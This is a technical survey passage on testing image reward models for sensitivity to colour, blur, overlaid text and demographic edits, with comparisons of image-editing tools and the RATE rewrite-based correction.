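Many CLIP-based scorers shrink the picture to 224 pixels a side before scoring it. In a 1,024-pixel picture, a blur with σ = 2 shrinks to less than half a pixel, so the model receives almost the same input with and without the blur. If the score doesn't fall, the reason may only be that resizing removed the fine detail. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* suggests that encoders with a fixed input size may lose fine detail more easily than those that accept varying sizes, such as Qwen2.5-VL. It also cites a test of 84 CLIP models in which the encoder's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur. Comparing scorers' sensitivity to blur therefore requires testing each one at a range of blur strengths, preferably with the blur applied both before and after resizing.

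If the tester saves the edited pictures as JPEGs but scores the unedited pictures from their original files, every score difference includes the effect of an extra round of compression. The unedited pictures should go through the same loading and saving steps as the edited ones.

A large edit may also produce a picture unlike anything in the scorer's training data. The score of a photograph at s = 4 is therefore weak evidence of how the scorer treats ordinary variation in colour. One safeguard is to keep edited pictures within the range of colourfulness found in, say, the middle 95% of the generator's own pictures. Which edits fall outside the training data depends on the scorer, since some developers include random colour changes in training, as *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes.

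Finally, the prompt may specify a particular look. "Neon signs at night" implies strong colour, "a foggy morning" weak colour and "a black-and-white portrait" none. Testers can use prompts that mention neither colour nor light for the main estimate and run the others separately. For those other prompts, the score should move in a known direction.

### Measured sensitivity to colour and light

Direct measurements of human preference models are scarce. The clearest is a small test in the appendix of *Guidance Matters* (2026). It set 20 random photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, to several saturation levels and calculated the rank correlation between saturation and score for each photograph.

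| Scorer | Significant rise with saturation | Rise, not significant | No significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| ImageReward | 14 | 2 | 4 |

If saturation had no effect, a two-sided test at the 5% level would find a significant rise in an average of about 0.5 photographs out of 20, so 14 is far beyond chance. But a correlation doesn't show how far the score moves or where it peaks, and nobody collected people's choices between the same photographs. The result therefore establishes that the two scores usually rise with saturation, but not that they rise too much. Part of the effect may accurately reflect human taste. *Guidance Matters* argues that people naturally prefer colourful pictures, and cites psychological research on how colour and saturation affect people's enjoyment of images.

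The main experiments in *Guidance Matters* vary the guidance scale, a generator setting that controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt. High values also tend to oversaturate colours. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score (multiplied by 100) rose and then levelled off, from 31.45 at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20. Over 100 prompts, raising the scale from 5.5 to about 8.9 increased the average HPSv2 score from 28.51 to 29.05, ImageReward from 0.845 to 0.990 and HPSv3 from 6.84 to 7.61. The LAION aesthetic predictor's average barely changed, from 6.112 to 6.103.

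PickScore rose only from 22.50 to 22.64 in the same comparison. If HPSv2's learned factor is close to 100, its gain was about four times PickScore's on the scale of the choice rule. *Guidance Matters* exempts PickScore from the general rise with guidance in a figure caption, but its discussion lists PickScore among the scorers that large guidance scales strongly affect. Guidance also changes the picture's content and how well it matches the prompt, so none of these score changes isolates the effect of colour.

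The best-known claim about PickScore and colour comes from research on inpainting, in which a model fills in a masked part of a picture. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) described HPSv2 as favouring bright, vivid, detailed images and PickScore as tending the opposite way. They generated 16 candidate fillings for each masked picture, used a scorer to pick the best and worst, and trained an inpainting model to prefer the best one. They did this with nine scorers and two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and compared the trained models' outputs.

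Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, report ratings of the outputs by the vision-language model GPT-4. For composition, higher ratings mean more complexity.

| Inpainting model | Scorer that chose the training pairs | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
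| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

This is weaker evidence than a perturbation would give, because the scorers chose between whole pictures that differed in many ways, and training then added its own effects. The colour gap is 10.6 points for BrushNet but only 1.2 for FLUX.1 Fill, which suggests that much of the gap depends on the inpainting model. The comparison also has no ratings of either inpainting model from before training, so PickScore could have made the pictures dimmer, or HPSv2 could have made them brighter while PickScore changed little.

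Other results from the same study favour the latter. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate 1,000 preference pairs from each scorer's training data. In HPSv2's data, winning images outscored losing ones by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In PickScore's data the gaps were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. Training on such data would lead a model to ignore brightness and colour rather than prefer dim, muted pictures. Training FLUX.1 Fill with HPSv2's choices also raised its average PickScore slightly more than training it with PickScore's own choices (22.356 against 22.341, from 22.327 before training), which would be odd if the two scorers had opposite preferences.

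The evidence that HPSv2 scores rise with vivid colour is fairly good, since the saturation test and the inpainting study agree. The evidence that PickScore favours dim, muted and simple images is much weaker. A saturation and brightness sweep of PickScore on a few hundred photographs would take a few hours and could settle the question, but no published study appears to include one. Published sweeps of brightness or contrast are also hard to find for HPSv2, ImageReward, MPS and HPSv3.

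People's responses to lightness offer a rough comparison. In *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), aesthetic ratings of unaltered photographs had almost no correlation with mean lightness (r = −0.017). The correlation was −0.135 when the analysis also included versions that people had deliberately made uglier or more beautiful. People who made pictures uglier used the whole range of lightness, some going too dark and others too bright. A correlation near zero could therefore hide a peak in ratings at moderate lightness, and a scorer that imitated people well might have the same peak.

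### Probes with overlaid text

CLIP learned from captioned web images, many of which contain words that their captions repeat. A CLIP-based scorer might therefore score a picture higher because the prompt's words are written in it. Printing words on a picture tests this, but the print also covers part of the picture and adds sharp edges, so the probe needs controls.

The tester makes four copies of a picture and places a box of the same size in the same position on each. One box contains the prompt's words, one contains unrelated words, one contains scrambled letters and one is blank. The best choice of unrelated words is another picture's prompt, because the tester can then score every copy under both prompts. The hypothetical scores below are for a photograph of a dog on a beach.

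| Content of the box | Prompt: "a dog on a beach" | Prompt: "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Blank | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Scrambled letters | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| "a bowl of soup" | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| "a dog on a beach" | 5.3 | 1.8 |

Printing the dog prompt on the picture raises its score by 0.3 over the original. The blank box alone lowers the score by 0.3, so the words themselves add 0.6. Scrambled letters score slightly below the blank box, which rules out a general reward for writing. Under the soup prompt (right-hand column), the words "a bowl of soup" add 1.0 to the blank-box score although the picture contains no soup. The same words slightly lower the score under the dog prompt. Only a response to words that match the prompt would produce that reversal.

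A probe should use many phrases and average over them. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which studies printed words that make a model misclassify a picture, notes that the success rate varies with the word and shows that the similarity between word and picture matters. The letters must also stay legible after resizing, since 20-pixel letters on a 1,024-pixel picture are only about 4 pixels tall when the picture is resized to 224 pixels. CLIP's usual preprocessing also crops wide pictures to the central square, which can cut off text near the edges. Prompts that ask for writing, such as "a sign that reads OPEN", belong in a separate group, because the score should rise when the right words appear.

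The reverse probe removes text already in the image. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) located the text in LAION's web images and painted over it with an older, non-generative method that extends the surrounding colours. As a control, they painted over areas shaped like the text regions of other images. They used OpenAI's original CLIP to score how well each version matched its caption.

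| Version of images that contain text | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.3358 |
| All text removed | 0.2974 |
| Control for removing all text | 0.3260 |
| Only words shared with the caption removed | 0.2993 |
| Control for removing shared words | 0.3341 |

Removing all the text lowers the score by 0.038, but the control accounts for 0.010 of that, which leaves 0.029 for the text itself. Removing only the shared words lowers it by 0.035 more than its control does. Most of the effect therefore comes from words that match the caption, as in the hypothetical probe. Some images, however, scored higher without their text. The effect may be smaller in an unfiltered collection, because LAION had used this same CLIP to discard image–caption pairs with low scores, and images with matching text were more likely to pass that filter.

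Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2024), in *Scendi Score*, work on CLIP's image vector and leave the pixels alone. They estimate a matrix Γ that predicts image vectors from text vectors, then subtract the predicted part:

modified image vector = CLIP(image) − Γ · CLIP(text).

This subtraction reduces the influence of visible writing, but it is a poor control for a probe because, unlike an overlaid box, it can't distinguish a printed word from the object it names. In the paper's example, subtracting "pumpkin" also removes the influence of an actual pumpkin from the vector.

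### The TikZero test

Scientific figures are full of labels, so the problem is especially serious for anyone who scores them with CLIP. In *TikZero*, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) compared models that write programs for drawing figures from captions. They suspected that some models got high CLIPScores by copying words from the caption into the figure. To check, they applied ROT13 to every visible string in the generated figures and recalculated CLIPScore, using features from SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "red car" becomes "erq pne". The drawing and the length of each label stay the same, but the words no longer match the caption.

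They then divided the new average score by the old one. A low ratio means that much of the score depended on readable words.

| Model or source of figures | CLIPScore, original text | CLIPScore, after ROT13 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikZero (cosine version) | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 (language-model version) | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
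| Human-made figures | not given | not given | 50.8% |

Most TikZero models, which receive the caption only through simulated image features, kept 61–78% of their score. Models that read the caption directly as text kept 34–51%, except the original AutomaTikZ, which kept 75%. Belouadi and colleagues suggest that AutomaTikZ's very low starting score of 4.0 may explain its high ratio. TikZero+ also receives the caption as text, which is consistent with its lower ratio.

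AutomaTikZ v2 led TikZero by more than 5 CLIPScore points on the original figures but by less than 1 after ROT13, so most of its lead came from copied words rather than better drawings. The gap was also smaller in human judgments of how well the figures matched their captions than in the original CLIPScore results. Copying words isn't necessarily a fault, though. Human-made figures also lost about half their score after ROT13, because good figures often repeat terms from their captions.

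The share of the score kept is an inexact measure of how much of the score comes from string matching. ROT13 turns readable labels into nonsense, so the score may fall partly because the figure looks strange. Replacing the labels with real but unrelated words of similar length would separate these effects. The ratio also assumes that a score of zero means no match, but CLIP often gives an unrelated picture and caption a similarity well above zero, which pushes the ratio up. The 91% that LAION's images kept after text removal, relative to the control, is therefore not comparable with TikZero's percentages. Subtracting the average score under unrelated captions before dividing would make the ratios more comparable.

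No equivalent test seems to exist for PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, MPS or HPSv3. PickScore and HPSv2 probably show some effect, since both started from CLIP-H, which was trained on LAION's images. Lin and colleagues rendered common words on blank backgrounds and found that a CLIP model trained on LAION's data responded to them more strongly than OpenAI's original CLIP did. Training on human choices may have weakened this response, because people may well prefer pictures without stray words.

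Generators' behaviour can't settle the question either. *Type-R* (2024) suggests that CLIP's response to words may explain why a rival system with plain backgrounds and prominent text earned higher CLIP scores, but did not isolate the cause. *StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted pictures in which a generator had written words from the prompt even though the prompt didn't ask for text. The count rose from 21 for the original generator to 218 after further training that combined several specialist models. One specialist was trained with PickScore, but another was trained to render text accurately, which alone could explain the increase. Running the overlay probe on PickScore and on the CLIP-H it started from, with the same pictures and phrases, would show whether training on human preferences strengthened or weakened the response to matching words.

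## Editing tools that change one factor in a picture

The formulas for colour and light can't make a person look older or turn a male doctor into a female one, so testers need a generative model for such target factors. The tools differ mainly in what they hold fixed, and all of them can introduce off-target changes, or differences the tester did not ask for.

### Moving along a direction in a latent code

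A latent code is a list of numbers from which a model can draw a picture. Similar codes give similar pictures, and some directions in the space of codes correspond to recognisable properties, such as age or a smile. Mannering and colleagues edited their celebrity portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, which uses these directions as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the picture into a code z, which captures most of its content.
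2. The model runs its noise-removal process backwards and turns the picture into a noise map. The map stores the details that z leaves out.
3. A linear classifier, trained on labelled pictures, predicts an attribute from z. Its weights form a vector w, the direction in which the predicted attribute rises fastest.
4. The tester computes z′ = z + a · w / ‖w‖, where a is the edit strength.
5. The model draws a new picture from z′ and the original noise map.

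The edit leaves the noise map and the part of the code perpendicular to w unchanged. An edit strength of zero gives a close copy of the original image.

The main weakness is that w picks up whatever tends to accompany the label in the training pictures. If labellers called young faces attractive more often than old ones, moving along the "attractive" direction will probably make a face younger too. Suppose the directions for smiling (w₁) and youth (w₂) each have length 1, and their dot product is 0.3. Moving one unit along w₁ also moves the code 0.3 units towards youth. The tester can use w₁ − 0.3 · w₂ instead, which leaves predicted youth unchanged and keeps 91% of the change in predicted smiling. This correction works only for labelled attributes.

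A generative adversarial network (GAN) generates an image from a random latent code, and testers can find directions in its codes in the same way. A standard GAN has no encoder, so the base image is usually generated. Testers can search for a code that reproduces a real photograph, but the match is often only approximate.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) note in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* that equal steps in different parts of a GAN's latent space can change an attribute by different amounts. For age and expression, they moved each face until a separate model's prediction reached a set level, then divided that distance into equal steps. This makes edit strengths more comparable between faces than using the same value of *a* for all of them, if the predictions are accurate.

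### Two prompts with shared noise and attention

Changing one or two words of a prompt can change the whole picture. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt for a photo of a doctor, where replacing "Hispanic female" with "Asian male" may also alter the background. Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method for diffusion models, reduces such unintended changes by making the two generations share their starting noise and part of their computation.

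The shared part is cross-attention, the operation through which the prompt's words influence the picture. At each denoising step, the generator computes

M = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) and output = M · V,

where Q comes from the unfinished picture, K and V come from the prompt, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The matrix M contains an attention map for each word, which gives the word's weight in every region of the picture. Prompt-to-Prompt takes M from the first prompt and reuses it for the second, but still takes V from the second prompt. The word "female" then acts on the same regions as "male" did, and the desk and walls stay roughly where they were.

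A setting called p is the fraction of denoising steps in which the pictures share attention maps, so with p = 0.8 and 50 steps, they share maps for 40 steps. A high value preserves the layout but may also keep the male doctor's short hair and jawline, which leaves the edit incomplete. A low value allows a larger change but also lets the background change. No single value suits every edit, so Howard and colleagues made 100 candidates for each set of prompts, with p drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.9, and filtered the results.

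Even at a high p, the method copies only where each word acts in the picture, so any pixel may change. The value of p controls how similar the two pictures are, but not how much the target factor changes. Testers can roughly control this edit strength by scaling the attention weight of a single word.

### Instruction-based editors

An instruction-based editor takes a picture and a request such as "make the hair red" and returns a new picture. Developers train these editors on examples containing a picture, an instruction and an edited result. InstructPix2Pix, an early editor, learned from pairs of pictures made with Prompt-to-Prompt, so it could also have learned that method's unwanted changes.

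Current editors receive the original picture in different ways. FLUX.1 Kontext processes an encoded copy of the original alongside the new picture, so details can carry over at every denoising step. Qwen-Image-Edit uses a vision-language model to encode the original and the instruction together. Google's Nano Banana is a closed service, so testers can't inspect it or count on the same version staying available.

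These editors redraw the whole picture, so nothing guarantees that the rest of it stays the same, and how much they preserve depends on their training. The tester can adjust the strength of an edit only through words such as "slightly". The great advantage of these editors is that a tester can request almost any change to any picture.

*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 editors on 1,200 requests modelled on those of real users. One judge model compared how well the editors followed instructions, and another compared how well they preserved what they weren't asked to change. The results are Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

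| Editor | Following instructions | Preserving the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 | 846 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 | 1,108 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 1,095 | 972 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | 1,007 | 1,070 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 849 | 840 |
| GLM-Image | 787 | 1,109 |

GPT Image 1.5 follows instructions best but is nearly the worst at preservation. Based on the ratings, Nano Banana Pro would win about 82% of preservation comparisons against it. In a separate test, the preservation judge agreed with human experts on about 82% of pairs, so small gaps between editors are weak evidence of a real difference.

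GLM-Image has the highest preservation rating of all 16, but Jiang and colleagues attribute this to under-editing, since a picture that barely changes is easy to preserve. In a probe, an edit that does nothing gives a score difference near zero, which a tester could mistake for evidence that the scorer is unbiased. Testers need to check both that the target factor changed and that everything else stayed the same.

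Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) ran the most detailed test on faces in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*. They gave six editors, including Nano Banana, FLUX Kontext Pro and Qwen-Edit, series of four instructions about hair, accessories or head position. The editors made an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Several changed the hair colour when asked only for a new hairstyle. The count covers changes to hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, but not to the background, lighting or skin. A probe that makes one edit to each picture may have a lower rate of unrequested changes than a series of four.

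The same study shows why a single overall grade is a poor check on an edit. In one example, a vision-language model gave an edit 0.8 out of 1 for following the instruction without unwanted changes, although the editor had changed the hair colour as well as the hairstyle. Nair and colleagues instead identified what had changed by recording each face's attributes before and after every edit.

Unrequested changes were more common for men, especially dark-skinned men, and for older people. The result for dark-skinned men comes from photographs of only 16 men, so it may partly reflect those individuals. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, found that editing tools lightened the skin in 72–75% of outputs from Indian and Black portraits, compared with 44% of those from White portraits.

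Rankings also depend on the kind of picture. In *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026), which uses satellite images, a GPT editor preserved the background best when the task was to show change over time. Grok often rebuilt the whole image. In *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026), many of whose tasks involve marking or filling simple shapes, Nano Banana Pro made the right change in 53.0% of cases and also met the preservation requirement in 48.7%, so it failed far more often to make the right change than to preserve the rest. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) already includes newer editors such as Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image-3.0 and FLUX.2 Max. A tester should therefore measure preservation on a sample of the probe's own pictures, using the same editor version that will make the edits.

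### Masked inpainting

For inpainting, the tester supplies a mask m, which is 1 in the region that the model may redraw and 0 elsewhere. A simple version starts with noise inside the mask. After each denoising step, it replaces everything outside the mask with the original picture, with noise added to match the current step. Other inpainting models, such as FLUX.1 Fill, take the mask and the visible part of the picture as extra inputs. In either case, the tester can finish by pasting the original pixels back:

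x′ = m · g + (1 − m) · x,

where x is the original and g is the model's output. Every pixel outside the mask is then identical to the original, a guarantee that no other generative tool here offers. Without this last step, small differences usually remain, because most generators work on a compressed version of the picture and decompression is inexact.

The model can change anything inside the mask. To add glasses, it has to redraw the area around the eyes, and it may change the eyes too. A tight mask can cut off the shadow that the glasses should cast on the cheek, but a wider one lets the model change more of the face. Masks help little with changes to age, lighting or artistic style, which affect most of the picture.

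For edits to clothing or background, the tester can keep the face out of the redrawn region. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) measured the similarity between face-recognition vectors before and after editing, and found it was 0.766 with a mask shielding the face and 0.389 without one.

Some researchers have combined masks with instruction-based editors by finding the relevant region automatically. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) does this for Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit and keeps the compressed picture outside the region close to the original. If the editor shifts the layout, the old and new parts no longer line up, and the result can look like two pictures stitched together. *SR-Edit* (2026) pulls the area outside the region gradually towards the original instead of replacing it outright. This can preserve slightly less of the original, and it sometimes blends old content into the edit, for example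 when the instruction was to replace a wooden cabin with a large tent. Exact replacement, with visibly seamed pictures discarded, is usually better for a probe because a seam is easier to spot than a slight drift across the background.

### Separate generations from parallel prompts

The simplest approach is to generate pictures separately from prompts that differ only in the target factor, such as "a photo of a male programmer" and "a photo of a female programmer". The two pictures can then differ in any other factor too. Using the same starting noise for both may make them more alike, but the layout can still change.

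In *TIBET*, Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023) used this approach to study bias in generators. They made 48 pictures for each prompt and compared whole sets rather than pairs. Someone testing a scorer can likewise compare the average scores of two sets. This is less precise than comparing matched pairs, so it takes many more pictures to detect the same effect.

More pictures would restore the precision but wouldn't remove the generator's associations. Chinchure and colleagues note that generators often depict a computer programmer as a man with glasses. If glasses are less common in pictures of female programmers, the score gap includes the effect of glasses. The comparison measures the effect of changing a word in a particular generator's prompt. This is useful for predicting how a scorer would filter that generator's output, but it is weak evidence about the scorer's response to gender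 alone.

Other methods can also use independent pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues generated 360 pictures with FLUX.1-dev, three for each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation. They searched for starting noise that would make another generator produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor". The search sometimes failed, particularly for combinations that generators rarely depict.

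### How the matched sets were built

Audits of race and gender often use ready-made sets of matched pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues used the three below, which were built to test face recognition or vision-language models.

| | CausalFace | SocialCounterfactuals | PAIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,200 faces from 100 starting faces | 170,832 pictures in 13,824 sets | 200 pictures in 50 sets |
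| Factors | 3 races and 2 genders, plus pose, lighting, age and expression | 6 races, 2 genders and 5 physical characteristics, two factors at a time | 2 skin tones and 2 genders |
| Generator | EG3D, a GAN | Stable Diffusion with Prompt-to-Prompt | Midjourney 4 and 5 |
| Filtering | Human selection, then an algorithm that favours varied face shapes | Three automatic filters | Manual check |

Liang and colleagues built CausalFace by extending the method of Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), who made matched series of synthetic faces in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. Liang's team used a public classifier to label 100,000 generated faces by race and gender, then trained linear classifiers on those labels to find directions in the latent space for changing each attribute. They took 1,000 starting faces and made six versions of each, one for every combination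 of race (East Asian, Black or White) and gender. They kept 300 starting faces that a human annotator found realistic and correctly varied, then reduced these to 100 with distinct face shapes. For each of the 600 resulting faces, they made 16 further versions, four each for pose, lighting, age and expression. They also painted everything outside the head white.

Nine people rated each face on attributes including age, expression, gender and skin tone. Their ratings generally agreed with the intended changes, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can alter other attributes. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) named the dataset in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* and found small differences in brightness between the race and gender groups. They used a larger version with 18,000 faces, so auditors should report which version they used.

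Matching can also remove a lot of variation. In their results, CLIP's social judgments varied more between different starting faces of the same race and gender than between matched faces of different races or genders.

Howard and colleagues built SocialCounterfactuals by combining 260 occupations, four opening phrases and pairs of attributes into 54,080 captions, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". They generated 100 candidates per caption, or about 5.4 million pictures, and about 3% passed all three filters. The first filter required a CLIP similarity of at least 0.2 between each picture and its caption, and of more than 0.2 between pictures in the same set. The second removed sexual and other unsafe content. The third used CLIP to remove sets in which too few pictures showed their intended attributes. In a sample of 100 sets varying race and gender, the third filter raised the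 share of pictures that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

That check doesn't establish that the backgrounds match. The similarity threshold of 0.2 is also weak, since even unrelated photographs often have a higher CLIP similarity. Filtering with CLIP is a further problem for audits of CLIP-based scorers, because it favours pictures in which CLIP easily detects race or gender, and those pictures may produce larger score differences than typical ones.

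PAIRS is much smaller and relies on human judgment. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, wrote 20 occupational scenes, 20 everyday scenes and 10 that a viewer could read as criminal or innocent, such as a person opening a window. They generated one acceptable picture for each scene, then used Midjourney's "variation" command with a changed prompt until they had a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in similar settings. They accepted minor background differences that wouldn't affect how a person interpreted the scene. That standard suits questions about someone's occupation, but an image reward model may respond to details irrelevant to occupation. The set is also too small to detect subtle effects. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, a tester with 50 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting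 a shift of about 0.08.

### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Control over strength | Preservation of identity and background | Range of factors | Base image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder | Numerical, in both directions | Usually good for small edits, but correlated attributes may shift | Labelled attributes in the kind of picture the model learned from | Real or generated |
| GAN | Numerical, in both directions | Similar, though large edits may change identity | Labelled attributes in the kind of picture the model learned from | Generated; real photographs need an approximate code |
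| Prompt-to-Prompt | Indirect, through word weights | Layout usually similar, details and identity less so | Most things a prompt can describe | Generated; real photographs need an extra step to recover the noise |
| Instruction-based editor | Through wording only | Varies widely between editors and pictures | Widest | Real or generated |
| Masked inpainting | Mostly through wording | Exact outside the mask if the tester pastes the pixels back, uncertain inside | Factors confined to one region | Real or generated |
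| Parallel prompts | Through wording only | None guaranteed | Anything the generator can draw | None; both pictures are new |

For a smile or apparent age, a diffusion autoencoder is usually the best choice because the tester can vary the strength of the edit and measure how the score changes. A mask is better for a hat or a shirt, where most of the picture can stay untouched. An instruction-based editor suits factors that have no labelled direction and no clear boundary, such as turning a summer street into a winter one. As Mannering and colleagues point out, most human preference models were trained only on generated pictures, so a tester who starts from real photographs should repeat the probe on generated ones.

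## Unwanted changes that editing brings in, and how to correct for them

When a generative tool edits a picture, the difference in score reflects everything the tool changed. If adding a smile also smooths the skin, a scorer that favours smooth skin will seem to favour smiles. Testers can remove much of this error by comparing pictures that have all gone through the tool, but such comparisons cannot remove every error.

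### Kinds of off-target change

Some unwanted changes come from redrawing the picture, regardless of which edit the tester requested. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of changing age, gender, beards and baldness in CelebA portraits. One older type of generator blurred the faces, and another altered the contrast of the whole picture instead of the requested attribute. An editing tool can also make a picture sharper or more polished than the original. Measurements of this added polish are hard to find, but a reward model trained on judgments of quality may well score the edited picture higher because of it.

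Editing can also change who the sitter appears to be. Seo and colleagues gave three editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. No instruction asked for a different race, skin tone or gender, but vision-language models rated the sitter's apparent race as changed in 14% of the edits of Indian portraits and 1% of those of White portraits. People who rated 500 of the edits gave lower scores for skin lightening than the models, averaging about 3.2 against 3.6 on a scale where 3 means no change. Their ratings still differed significantly between racial groups. Brighter lighting also lightens skin in a picture, so a change in skin tone is hard to separate from a change in lighting.

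Accessories, hair and backgrounds change too, as in the matched faces that differ in earrings or facial hair.

Finally, an edit to one attribute may change others correlated with it, as when making a face more attractive also makes it younger. Whether the second change is off-target depends on the tester's question. Vishnubhatla and colleagues assume that age and gender affect beards and baldness, so when they change a person's gender, they also update the beard, and its loss is part of the effect of gender. The same loss is an error if the tester wants to know whether a scorer responds to gender apart from facial hair. Testers should decide which effect they want to measure before they make the edits.

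### How RATE uses a second rewrite

The best-developed correction comes from Reber and colleagues' work on text reward models. They asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a response and nothing else, but it often made other changes too, such as correcting typos or removing stray formatting codes. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), therefore rewrites each response twice and compares the two rewrites with each other.

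Let y be a response to prompt p, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y in which the attribute is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). For a response that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1), p) − r(Re(y, 0), p).

For a response that starts without it, the estimate is

r(Re(y, 1), p) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0), p).

Averaging the first formula over all responses with the attribute estimates the ATT, and averaging the second over the rest estimates the ATU. The ATE combines them as before. Neither formula uses the original response's score, so both sides of each comparison include the changes the language model tends to make.

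The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that off-target changes add to the reward without interacting with anything else:

reward = A(attribute, fixed features) + B(changeable features).

Fixed features are those that a rewrite leaves unchanged, such as the topic, while changeable features include grammar and word choice. The effect of length may therefore depend on the topic, but not on whether the grammar is correct.

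The second assumption is that every rewrite draws the changeable features at random from the same distribution, whichever way it changes the attribute. For example, a rewrite that lengthens a response must be as likely to fix its typos as one that shortens it. The assumption also means that off-target changes don't accumulate, because the second rewrite redraws the changeable features instead of adding to the first rewrite's changes.

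To prove this, let m be the average of B over the rewriter's distribution. The version with the attribute has an expected reward of A(1, fixed features) + m, and the version without it has A(0, fixed features) + m. Subtracting the second from the first removes m and leaves the true effect. With n independent responses and bounded rewards, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### What RATE found on text

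One of the published samples shows the effect of the correction. The attribute is whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should hardly affect the score. The original review began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scored 0.064. The first rewrite began with "Picture", had no typing errors and scored 0.096. The second rewrite began with "Imagine" again and scored 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 0.032, whereas RATE compares the two rewrites and gives an effect of −0.001.

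The correction can also shrink an effect that looks plausible. In eight randomly chosen answers to questions from an online forum, Reber and colleagues report scores that give an average effect of greater length of 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the two methods' results also differed greatly in the full dataset.

Reber and colleagues then tested RATE in a case where they could predict the answer. They used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, so the length of a film review should have had almost no effect on its score. They built 11 datasets of about 9,000 reviews each, across which the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100% and the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to 0%. Simple comparisons of long and short reviews showed a large effect of length once length and sentiment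 were correlated, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

Another test measured the effect of helpfulness using 5,148 responses, with the helpful ones made increasingly complex. The true effect was unknown but should have stayed the same. The estimate from comparing groups rose, while RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant. Estimates from a single rewrite also stayed nearly constant, though somewhat less stable. The test is therefore good evidence for rewriting, but only weak evidence that the second rewrite is necessary.

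RATE can also erase a real effect. In one sample, GPT-4o rewrote a helpful summary of treatments for anxiety to be less helpful, producing "There are pills and talking." When told to make this more helpful, it asked for more details instead. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The first rewrite had removed the information that the second needed, so RATE compared two unhelpful answers and gave an effect of −0.007. Similarly, an image editor that removes a hat and then puts one back will usually add a different hat. That may do no harm, but the comparison fails if the second edit adds no hat.

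In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to make pairs of responses that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of evaluations. People and models compared the same two rewrites, so any polish the rewriter added was in both responses. A tester who wants a human standard for an image probe should likewise show people the edited image beside a control that has gone through the same editing tool.

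No published study seems to have applied RATE to image reward models.

### Derivation: from rewrites to edited pictures

The following derivation adapts the idea to images, using invented numbers. Suppose a face without a smile scores 5.00, the smile itself adds t = 0.10, and each pass through the editing tool adds e = 0.06, perhaps because the tool smooths the skin.

The tester makes three new pictures from this base picture. For the edited picture, the tool adds a smile. For the no-change edit, the tool processes the base picture once without adding a smile. For the round-trip edit, the tool adds a smile in one pass and removes it in a second.

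The result depends on what the second pass does to the error. If the skin is already as smooth as the tool can make it, the error stays at e. If every pass smooths the skin further, the error grows to 2e.

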